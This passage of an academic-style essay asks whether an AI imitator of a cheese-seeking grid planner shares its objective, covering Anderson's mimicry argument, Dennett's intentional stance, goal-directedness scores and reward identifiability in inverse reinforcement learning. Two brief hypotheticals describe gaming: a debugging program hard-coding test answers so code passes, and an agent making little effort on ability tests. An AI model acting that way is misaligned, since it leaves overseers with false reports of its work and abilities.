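If the original theory encodes a stimulus as *I*, the rival encodes it as *f*(*I*). The rival's transformation undoes *f*, applies the original transformation *T*, and then applies *f* again. This gives *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*I*)))), which equals *f*(*T*(*I*)). The rival's decoder undoes the remaining *f* and applies the original decoder *D*, which gives *D*(*T*(*I*)), the response that the original theory predicts.

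The rival goes through one state for each state of the original, so it can also match response times if each step takes as long as the matching step in the original. Its steps may include translations, so Anderson had to assume that it performs the basic operations faster. He thought nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

His worked example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. One theory is that they rotate a mental picture of the letter a little at a time until it is upright. In Anderson's rival theory, they hold a list of statements about the letter's lines and angles, and change the angles a little at a time. If the formula is taken literally, they would convert the list into a picture, rotate the picture and convert it back into a list. But changing the numbers for the angles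 has the same result and is much simpler.

### Two maps of the same grid

One version of the scoring program writes out the distance from every cell to the cheese before it chooses a move. A rival program writes an arrow in every cell and follows the one in the mouse's cell. This table shows both maps for cheese in the fourth column of the second row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
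|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 → | 3 → | 2 → | 1 ↓ | 2 ← |
| Row 2 | 3 → | 2 → | 1 → | 0 (cheese) | 1 ← |
| Row 3 | 4 → | 3 → | 2 → | 1 ↑ | 2 ← |
| Row 4 | 5 → | 4 → | 3 → | 2 ↑ | 3 ← |
| Row 5 | 6 → | 5 → | 4 → | 3 ↑ | 4 ← |

Distances can be translated into arrows by pointing each cell's arrow at the neighbour with the smallest number, using the planner's rule for ties. Following the arrows from each cell to the cheese and counting the steps recovers the distances. From column 2 of row 4, for instance, the arrows go right twice and up twice, so the distance is 4. Each of the 25 cheese positions has its own distance map, and each map has a different translation, so the formula applies. Under the formula, the arrow program recovers the distances and picks the smallest. This always gives the direction of the arrow, so following the arrow directly produces the same move with far less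 computation.

The formula for transformations works the same way. Suppose someone mirrors the grid left to right, and each program has to update its map without looking at the grid again. The distance program moves every number to the mirrored cell. The arrow program could recover the distances, mirror them and draw new arrows, but it can also just move every arrow to the mirrored cell and swap the left and right directions.

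Translating the arrows back into distances depends on every step costing the same. In a corridor of three cells with the cheese at the far end, the distances are 2, 1 and 0 if each step costs 1. If the middle cell is muddy and costs 3 to enter, they are 4, 1 and 0. The arrows are the same in both cases, so nobody can recover the distances from them. The arrow program still makes the right moves, because the moves don't depend on the mud. Anderson's condition is therefore sufficient for matching behaviour but not necessary. The distances would matter only if some action depended on them, for example if the demonstrator gave up on cheese that cost more than 3 to reach. An arrow program would then have to store the total cost as well.

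### Where the ranking goes

"Follow the arrow" does not compare anything, but a program that uses it also needs a way to produce the arrows. A program built on Anderson's formula would work out the distances and translate them into arrows, so it would still rank the cells, only at an earlier stage. A second program could store all 25 arrow maps, but with 24 arrows in each, it would be the 600-move lookup table again. A third could draw each arrow by the comparison rule. All three would hold the same arrow map while they ran, but only the first would rank outcomes.

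The same formula fits all of these programs because it describes each process only by its inputs and outputs. The question of which mechanism produces the behaviour therefore arises again for each of the three processes.

The formula also doesn't guarantee a mimic that does no ranking. The decoding process it guarantees, *D* · *f*⁻¹, contains *D*, which is the step that compares the numbers in the distance program. Such a mimic exists only if some shortcut gives the same result without running *D*, and each shortcut must be demonstrated separately.

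### Physiology, parsimony and efficiency

Anderson made three exceptions to his conclusion, the clearest being physiological evidence. If someone opened the brain and found a grid of points that matched the shape of an object, he would accept this as direct observation of a picture. But the evidence available in 1978 was much less direct. Studies had found that the right half of the brain does better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Anderson argued that both halves might store statements and differ only in what the statements were about, or in the procedures each half applied to them.

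Parsimony might show whether people have one code for all information or separate codes for pictures and words, but he doubted that it could show what any code was like. He had the same doubt about efficiency, though his example is good. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists. Its successor INTERLISP added arrays and strings, because lists could hold the same information but were much slower. By analogy, he found it compelling that people would have three codes, for spatial, verbal and abstract information, although a single code would be more parsimonious.

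The two maps differ in efficiency in the same way. After a quarter-turn of the grid, the distance program only has to move its numbers. If the arrow program turns its arrows with the grid, 8 of the 24 are correct. The other 16 are in cells where two first steps are equally good. The planner still goes sideways in these cells, but the turned arrows point up or down, so the program has to recompute each of them. An engineer would choose distances for a task with many quarter-turns.

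Evolution or training may not make the same choice, and Buller warns against assuming that it does in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. He cites an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer for longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference. Sternberg proposed that they searched the whole list even after finding the digit, which is wasteful. The training loss for behavioural cloning does not penalise wasted computation, so an imitator with spare capacity may well use an inefficient method.

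### The critics

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies. One was assuming that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, so that converting one into the other loses no information. The muddy corridor shows that this assumption can be false. Even then, we can't infer the mechanism from behaviour, because the arrow program produces the same behaviour without the lost information.

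Hayes-Roth also held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. This is true if the processes stay the same, because "pick the smallest" doesn't work on a map of arrows. Anderson lets the processes change to compensate, so the outputs can stay the same, though the amount of work may change.

Another alleged fallacy was to assume that two theories deserve equal credibility if they account for the same data. This criticism is stronger, because someone who builds a theory by translating a successful rival has not predicted anything independently. Anderson replies that a successful prediction does count in a theory's favour, but that the credit belongs to the representation and processes together, since the same representation with other processes would have predicted something else. That is a fair answer about representations, but it doesn't make all pairs of representation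 and processes equally plausible, and nobody has to take a contrived pair seriously just because it fits the data.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, returns to a dispute he joined in 1979. He agrees with the linguist Noam Chomsky that the mere possibility of another theory, which nobody has yet formulated, does not make a question undecidable. Physicists accept this possibility, and psychologists can too. On this view, Anderson had found only the underdetermination common to all science. Pylyshyn adds that what a theory claims is separate from how anyone could test it. Two theories may fit all the current evidence and still make different claims about what is inside the head, and nobody can say in advance which observations will be relevant.

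This is a convincing argument against giving up, and it fits Anderson's own exception for physiological data. But his rival theories can be written down explicitly. The formula shows how, and for the grid the result is a simple program. In most sciences, researchers who face two such theories look for another experiment of the same kind. A tester who already knows the complete policy would learn nothing from more input-output experiments. New evidence may still settle the question, as in ordinary cases of underdetermination, but it has to be of a different kind.

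### The same outputs or the same steps

Computer scientists and philosophers call two procedures *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Buller discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be calculating

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*,

or it might add 2*n* − *n* at the end instead of *n*. The outputs agree for every input, but the second procedure involves an extra doubling and subtraction. Buller calls two procedures *strongly equivalent* if, besides agreeing on outputs, each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the counterparts follow one another in the same order.

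By this definition, Anderson's mimic is strongly equivalent to the original, since *f* pairs up their states. Whether the two grid programs are strongly equivalent depends on what counts as a single step. They are if we count the finished map as one state and the choice of a move as one step, but not if we count smaller steps, because "pick the smallest" reads up to four numbers and compares them, while "follow the arrow" reads one arrow.

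Pylyshyn answers this with the idea of a *functional architecture*, the set of basic operations built into a system. For him, strongly equivalent systems must share an algorithm, its data structures and the functional architecture, so a program that stores arrows is not strongly equivalent to one that stores distances. He allows that a computer can reproduce another machine's basic operations in software, but strong equivalence then holds only for the reproduced machine. This complication is hard to avoid with neural networks, because their built-in operations are mostly additions and multiplications, whatever they have learned. If a network compares distances, it uses a great many of these operations to do so, and an investigator has to decide at what level to look for the comparison.

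### Response times, errors and explanations

A tester can observe other things besides a system's choice of action, such as how long it takes to respond. Suppose an imitator takes longer to choose a move when the cheese is farther away. We would expect this if it traces the route one step at a time, but not if it looks up the move in a table. However, a table with a built-in delay could produce the same times. Pylyshyn says that no psychologist would treat the two explanations as equal, because a theory in which the time depends on the number of operations is better than one that merely calculates a time and attaches it to the answer.

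This preference is reasonable, but Buller shows that it depends on substantial assumptions. A theory can list the steps in a computation without specifying how long they take. If people solve problem A more slowly than problem B, a theory on which A needs fewer steps could still be correct, because the steps for A might run in slower neurons. He concludes that response times can generally distinguish between theories only if each type of step corresponds to a fixed type of brain event and the theories specify which. Sternberg's conclusion about memory also depends on an assumption of this kind.

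The assumption is much easier to justify for software, because engineers can find out how long a processor takes to perform each operation. Even so, fast answers are more informative than slow ones. If tracing one step of a route takes 10 nanoseconds, tracing 40 steps in sequence takes 400, so an imitator that answers in 100 nanoseconds did not trace all 40 steps in sequence after seeing the situation. If it takes a second to answer, it could be using almost any mechanism, because the output of a fast mechanism can be delayed.

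Buller points out that an error is an output like any other. If the complete policy is known, so are its errors, and every theory still in contention already predicts them. Errors can help distinguish these theories when we know something about how faults arise. Suppose a fault changes the distance in column 2 of row 4 of the map above from 4 to 0. The move changes in three of the neighbouring cells, because the mouse now steps into the damaged cell. If the fault changes an arrow instead, the move changes only in that arrow's cell. A cluster of errors would therefore favour the distance map, as long as faults affect one entry at a time. The arrow program would need three faults in the right places to produce the same cluster.

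Psychologists also ask people how they solved a problem, and a tester can ask a language model the same question. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson that Buller describes, people often failed to report what had influenced their answers. Others who had only read about the set-up predicted the same explanations that participants gave. The participants seemed to be offering plausible theories about themselves rather than remembering what had happened. Critics have challenged this interpretation, but Buller's second objection does not depend on it. Someone who says "then I saw that the rule applied" is reporting the result of a process, and many processes could have produced that result.

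### Networks with a fixed amount of computation

A feedforward network passes each input once through a fixed series of layers, so it performs the same number of operations every time. It takes about as long to choose a move when the cheese is thirty steps away as when it is next to the mouse, so its response times give almost no evidence about how it chooses. A language model spends more computation on a longer answer, but roughly the same amount on each token. Its output probabilities may show which actions ranked second and third, but these probabilities are part of the policy, so a tester who knows the complete policy already has them.

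The number of layers in a network can help test which mechanism it uses, somewhat as response times do in psychology. Suppose a network has ten layers, and in each layer a cell can receive information only from the cells next to it. If the network works out distances by passing them along the route, one cell per layer, it can handle routes of up to ten steps. A sharp drop in accuracy beyond ten steps would fit this mechanism, while success on winding routes of thirty steps would rule it out. But the drop would not show that the network computes distances, because a network that passed arrows along would have the same limit.

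### Finding a shortcut

Passing arrows along is an alternative that works in grids with walls, where the comparison rule fails and a table quickly becomes too large to store. The program starts by marking the cheese's cell. In each round, every unmarked open cell that borders a marked one gets an arrow pointing to it, using the planner's rule to break ties, and counts as marked from the next round on. When the mouse's cell gets an arrow, the mouse follows it. A cell six steps from the cheese gets its arrow in the sixth round, pointing to a cell five steps away, so the mouse always takes a shortest route.

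The program never stores or compares distances, yet it assigns arrows to cells exactly in order of their distance from the cheese. It searches, but it has no explicit objective function of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. Someone who knew the complete policy for every walled grid could not tell whether this program or one that compares distances produced it.

Anderson's construction proves that a complete policy does not fix the form in which a system stores its information, as long as the translation is reversible and there is no limit on the processes. It does not prove that every system that ranks outcomes has a practical counterpart that behaves the same way without ranking them. A lookup table can always reproduce the behaviour if it may be any size. For an imitator of known size and speed, someone has to find a shortcut that fits those limits, as "follow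 the arrow" does in the open grid. If nobody can find one, that is some evidence that the imitator ranks outcomes, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

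## Whether having an objective is more than behaving as if one had it

The arrow-passing program and a program that compares distances both take a shortest route to the cheese in every walled grid. Asking which of them really has the objective of reaching the cheese assumes that having an objective takes more than behaving this way. Daniel Dennett rejected that assumption, holding that a system wants cheese if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as wanting cheese.

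### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A mouse with a piece of cheese two cells to its right ought to believe that the cheese is there and ought to want it, so the observer predicts that it will step right.

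For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in great variety by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room, although it behaves as if it believed that it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do, because we already knew that it would stay put and chose them to fit.

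Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so perhaps we are believers only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians did not see this, they would miss a real pattern in the world. He concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

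### Real patterns and what produces them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the "bit map", which lists every item one by one. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Describing the bars and then listing the wrong dots takes fewer than 900 bits, unless too many dots are wrong.

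A bit map of the mouse's moves in the open 5 by 5 grid takes 1,200 bits, two for each of the 600 situations. The rule "Take a shortest route to the cheese, sideways first" replaces the whole list. If an imitator sometimes departs from this rule, each exception takes about 11 bits to record: 9.2 to identify the situation and 1.6 to specify which of the other three moves the mouse makes. Fifty exceptions would add about 540 bits, so the rule and its exceptions would still be much shorter than the bit map. By this test, the goal is a real pattern in the imitator's behaviour, whether the imitator is the lookup table or the scoring program.

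However, the comparison rule ("if the cheese's column number is higher, go right", and so on) compresses the 600 moves about as well without mentioning a goal, so Dennett's criterion gives no reason to prefer the goal in the open grid. It would give one if the grid had walls, because the comparison rule would then need a long list of exceptions to describe the planner's moves, while the goal would still cover all of them.

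Dennett distinguishes the pattern in behaviour from whatever produces it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern exists in the brain, written in an inner language of thought. In 1981 Dennett expected some version of this to be correct, because nobody had imagined another way for a brain of limited size to cope with so many situations. But he regarded it as a separate empirical claim that might be false. *Real Patterns* uses two programs to show how it could be false. One prints five sharp bars and then adds noise. The other scatters dots around five centres, then repeatedly picks a small window at random and turns all its dots to the majority colour. It also produces five fairly sharp bars, although nothing in it specifies their edges.

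Internal structure still matters on Dennett's account. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected it to that boiler. If engineers gave it the ability to see occupants shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the means to buy its own fuel, each addition would require more complicated machinery and make the device harder to transfer to another job. Dennett concludes that rich, predictable behaviour puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a system. But an internal state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that the intentional stance already predicts.

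### What happens to the three questions

If Dennett is right, a perfect imitator of the planner has the planner's objective, because the two behave the same way in the same surroundings. Passing arrows and comparing distances would still be different processes, but which one the imitator uses would not affect whether it has the objective.

The extrapolation question remains, because attributing a goal to a system means predicting what it will do in situations that nobody has tried. Treating Moore's counting machine as a cheese-seeker does not reliably predict its behaviour, even though its first 600 moves are consistent with seeking cheese. The comparison rule is a harder case. It fails once there are walls, but Dennett does not say how wide a range of situations the predictions must cover, so it is unclear whether this failure means that the rule lacks the objective.

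Dennett accepts that the question of what someone believes and wants may sometimes have no answer. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, and each man treats his occasional failures as noise. They can still disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. If each theory proves right in some of these disagreements, and neither man can find a pattern in his failures that would improve his theory, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right.

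Philosophers call this family of views *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They apply it to language models, which learn by imitating human text. Some people regard these models as cultural technologies, like a printing press, that only pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald point to cases where a model uses a new name to refer to something new, which would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own. Under interpretationism, a model could have these without being conscious or even intelligent.

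On this view, an interpretationist would choose between possible goals for a language model by comparing their predictions over many conversations. The goal "to produce exactly the words it produces" fits every output and predicts none, so it fails for the same reason as the lectern's desire to stay put. "To help the user" makes testable predictions, for example that the model will point out a mistake in a question even if the user has not noticed it. If the model instead continues a confused question with more confusion, as the person who wrote it might have done, "to continue the text as its author would" is the better hypothesis. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

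### Turning the stance into a number

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising a utility function *U* than by guessing at random. For a single decision among *n* options, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ],

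where *s* is the situation, *d* is the decision that the system makes, and E is the average over situations and decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The predictions come from a model agent that chooses *d* with probability

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[*U* | *d′*, *s*]),

with the sum running over all the options *d′*. The number β measures how well the model agent pursues *U*. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. Trying every β allows for a clumsy agent that has the goal but often fails. For each level of expected utility, this model agent is the most random policy that achieves it, so the model assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond how well it does.

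In the worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let *U* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is log 2, which gives the correct direction a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

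compared with log ½ ≈ −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

The same calculation works for the 600 situations in the open grid if we treat each move as a separate decision and let *U* be the number of steps by which it brings the mouse closer to the cheese. The planner always makes a best move, so the score approaches its maximum as β grows without limit. In 200 situations only one move is best, and the model predicts it with certainty, a gain of log 4 ≈ 1.39 over guessing. In the other 400 two moves are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of one half and gains 0.69. The average is 0.92 out of a possible 1.39. It falls short because the planner goes sideways first, which the goal of reaching the cheese doesn't predict. The table, the comparison rule and the scoring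 program also get 0.92.

Multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the score, which is an improvement on simpler methods. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for a mouse that always goes to the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, although the preference is the same. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would score as high as one that always approached it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign to distinguish the two cases if needed.

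But a policy can be far from random without following a goal. A score of 0.92 is good evidence that the mouse does not reach the cheese by luck, but no evidence that it is following a goal rather than the comparison rule. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier method by Orseau and colleagues (2018) that estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device". That method does include a rival explanation, but if the two explanations predict the same moves, the data support them equally, and only the tester's prior beliefs can favour one.

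The tester also has to decide which outcomes the utility may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this affects the content question. An agent crosses a small grid to a rewarded square while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four, each time scoring a policy that was optimal for the new reward. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because many policies do well when the task is easy. The score stayed high when an algorithm could search for the best-fitting utility function. The optimal agent heads for the nearest rewarded squares, so it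 looks as if it wants only those. An imitator trained on that agent would look the same, and its high score would be for a narrower objective than the one its demonstrator was optimising.

### Missing cheese and underspecified goals

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition fails when an agent cannot reach its goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at obtaining it, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. In this grid, every move has the same expected utility, so the model agent chooses uniformly at random among the four moves, and the score is log ¼ − log ¼ = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours still count as equally goal-directed.

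The answer is correct, but it is not a serious problem if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. They say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A zero in an empty grid means that the test was uninformative, and the tester should add some cheese. A mouse that searches the empty grid systematically, row by row, is a harder case. This behaviour is easy to understand from the intentional stance, since the mouse wants cheese and believes that there may be some. The mouse still scores zero for cheese, because the formula uses what its moves would actually achieve and ignores its beliefs, which are half of Dennett's strategy. Scoring the mouse over many grids, some with cheese and some without, would partly make up for this omission.

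In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the tester models the situation. If the utility function is fixed and gives both routes the same value, the formula gives zero under any model. But the choice of model matters if the tester searches for the best-fitting utility function, because a model that treats arriving from the left and from the right as different outcomes allows a utility function that assigns a higher value to one of them.

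Their questions about exactly which cheese the mouse wants have a general form. If we add one more condition to a goal that already has several, how can a tester tell which of the two goals an agent has? A tennis player, for example, may want to win the match, or to win it in under an hour. Often a test can separate the two, for instance by offering the player a slower but safer way to win. If no test could, Dennett would reply that language often forces us to state desires more precisely than we have them. In his example, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The customer wanted beans but had no number in mind. A tester can likewise establish that an imitator seeks cheese while leaving open whether buffalo cheese would do.

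Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such a measure can be objective, partly because of these cases. Their title places goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder, the phrase Dennett used for the conclusion he rejected in the Martian example. The tester does choose the framework, but once the tester has fixed the environment, the outcomes and the utility function, everyone who calculates the planner's score gets 0.92. A more practical difficulty is that the method assumes a single agent. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and known ways of solving such problems quickly come to require too much computation. This would affect tests of imitators of any demonstrator that plays against opponents.

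### Allowing for ability

A low score may also mean that an agent has the goal but lacks the skill. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that tries to separate a lack of goal-directedness from a lack of skill. It measures the agent's relevant abilities in controlled environments, then estimates how well an agent with those abilities could do on the full task and compares this with the agent's actual performance. According to Arghal and colleagues, the results for language models show that goal-directedness is measurably distinct from performance.

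Suppose two mice each reach the cheese in 60% of trials. The first has poor eyesight, and tests of its eyesight and movement show that it could succeed in at most 62%. The second could succeed in 95%. Only the first mouse is doing nearly everything it can to get the cheese. Comparing an imitator's success with its ability is fairer than looking at success alone, because imperfect copying may leave it less skilled than its demonstrator, whatever its objective. However, the ability tests are also behavioural. An agent that made little effort in them would appear less able than it is, so its performance on the full task would look closer to its best.

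### Policies as objects of study

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that behavioural tests should look for "policy-level regularities", such as the strategy an agent uses, as well as for success. Two debugging programs may both make code pass its tests, one by fixing the bug and the other by hard-coding the right answers for the test cases. If two policies score the same on success but differ in the property the tester cares about, success does not identify that property. A useful behavioural test must give different results whenever that property differs.

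One of their robotics examples shows how such a test can work. Raffin and colleagues (2023) found that a simple oscillator using no sensor data could compete with learned walking controllers on the usual benchmarks. When they added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. A single well-placed wall tests the comparison rule in the same way.

In this framework, φ is a property of the policy, so two systems with the same complete policy must have the same φ. Passing arrows and comparing distances are different strategies in the ordinary sense, but here they count as one. The framework therefore suits the extrapolation question but cannot address the mechanism question. Cherep and colleagues leave how a system produces its behaviour to interpretability research, which they regard as complementary.

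### The case for looking inside

Block uses the dictionary machine to argue that intelligence depends on what kind of processing produces the behaviour, and his argument applies to objectives too. The reply that such a dictionary could never exist does not apply to the mouse's table, which has only 600 entries. To be consistent, Dennett must say that the table wants cheese in the same minimal sense that a thermostat wants a warm room. He would accept this, since he sees no sharp line between thermostats and people.

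A realist about objectives can object that an objective can explain two programs' behaviour in different ways. The scoring program's 600 moves all lead towards the cheese because one procedure inside it ranks cells by their distance from the cheese, whereas the table's moves do so because the planner filled in the entries. The objective that explains the table's behaviour is therefore the planner's. Dennett's criterion can't distinguish these two cases, and the distinction matters when we ask whether an imitator itself represents its demonstrator's objective.

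Chalmers places the two sides in a longer debate. Donald Davidson proposed working out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. David Lewis allowed the use of all the physical facts about the person, including facts about the brain. Chalmers adds a third approach for AI systems, which starts from the algorithm, the weights and activations, and relevant facts about the environment. His eventual aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete and accurate log for an imitator would show directly whether reaching the cheese was among its goals.

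Writing such a log requires a theory of what makes an internal state a desire for one thing and not another. Chalmers says that most theories rely on information, use or both, which are the first two of Harding's criteria. The classic condition for desires is based on use. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This is very close to Dennett's criterion. A realist can also require that an identifiable internal state drives those actions, but still has to look at behaviour to find out what that state is a desire for.

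*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. Such states should be accurate, cohere with one another, occur across different domains, and guide what the system does. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for objectives, since the mouse's aim of reaching the cheese isn't false if the mouse fails. The last two conditions apply easily to objectives. A state that encodes the objective of reaching cheese should be active in both mazes and open grids, and should affect the mouse's moves in both.

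Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples where they already know whether what they are looking for is present. They can check whether a board square is occupied, but they have no independent record of a network's goals. Finding the concepts involved in a goal is also not enough to identify the goal. Chalmers points out that a system with the concepts *kill* and *humans* both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

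Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that a task can be hard to read from raw weights, but it doesn't show that the information is missing, because the weights determine everything a network does. One could run each network on examples of both tasks and see which it performs better. Still, they are right that mechanisms can differ, so a method that finds the goal in one imitator may fail on another.

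They also argue that a goal may depend partly on the environment. A mouse that searches for cheese might be aware only of searching for something yellow. Chalmers accepts that the content of an attitude can depend on a system's surroundings. He suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment, or settling for a description that does not need them, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". For the mouse, the description might be "the yellow thing in this grid".

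### What would show that an imitator has the objective

The table shows what each view would require of an imitator trained on the planner, and which of the three open-grid programs would qualify.

| View | Evidence that the imitator has the planner's objective | Programs that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | The goal reliably predicts its actions in a wide variety of situations | All three, in a minimal sense |
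| MacDermott and colleagues | A high score for the planner's utility function | All three, with equal scores |
| Everitt and colleagues | It does about as well as its measured abilities allow | All three |
| Cherep and colleagues | It keeps acting as the planner would when the tester changes the environment | All three or none, if their policies agree |
| A realist following Block | The process that selects its actions ranks outcomes as the planner does | The scoring program |
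| Chalmers | An internal state has reaching the cheese as its content and functions as a goal | The scoring program, and perhaps the comparison rule, since he allows that a thermostat has goals |

Harder tasks remove some of the disagreement. In large walled grids, neither the table nor the comparison rule could match the planner, so the question of whether they share its objective wouldn't arise. The disagreement about the arrow-passing program would remain, because on Dennett's view it has the planner's objective, while a realist who requires ranking would deny this. Both already agree about everything the program would do, so no further test of its behaviour could resolve their disagreement.

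## Recovering an objective from behaviour in many environments

Even if Dennett and a realist agreed that an imitator had an objective, they would still have to find out which one. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. It requires the agent's policy, a description of which actions lead to which states in the environment, and a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into actions.

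Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two uses of the method. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a task can accept any reward that leads to the right behaviour. Someone who wants to know an agent's objective needs the correct reward, and there are usually many candidates.

### Rewards that one environment cannot separate

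The simplest reward that fits the behaviour is a constant one. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so every policy is optimal for it, including the cheese-seeking planner's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no experiment can exclude this possibility, so they require a method to identify an agent's reward only if that reward is not constant. This is a large concession for imitators, because the lookup table moves like the planner but can fairly be described as having no objective.

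Rescaling is harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

*Potential-based shaping* changes the numbers much more. Attach any number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to each state *s*. Then change the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′* to

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for each step it has to wait.

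Suppose a mouse stands at a fork and will take two steps. On the left is an empty cell and then cheese worth 10. On the right are crumbs worth 4 and then an empty cell. If γ is 0.9, going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4, so the mouse goes left. Now suppose the fork has a potential of 5, the empty cell on the left has 10, the crumbs have −10, and the two final cells have 0.

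| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to empty cell (left) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 |
| Empty cell to cheese | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Fork to crumbs (right) | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × (−10) − 5 = −10 |
| Crumbs to empty cell | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 |

With the shaped rewards, going left gives a total of 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 and going right gives −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. The mouse still goes left, and both totals have fallen by exactly 5, the potential of the fork. The potential of each cell along the way is added when the mouse arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting cell remains, and it is the same for every route.

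The shaped reward gives nothing for reaching the cheese and 10 for walking away from the crumbs, so it is hard to tell from the numbers that this mouse likes cheese. But if an objective is a ranking of outcomes, the two functions express the same objective, since they rank the routes from any cell in the same order. Shaping therefore mostly doesn't matter for the content question. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to find a reward inside a system, because an imitator that had learned a reward might have learned the shaped one. The two functions can also rank routes differently if the discount changes. With γ at 0.3, the original rewards make going right worth 4 and going left worth 3, so the mouse goes right. Under the shaped rewards in the table, left is worth 4 and right is worth −7, so it goes left.

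### Separating wants from mistakes

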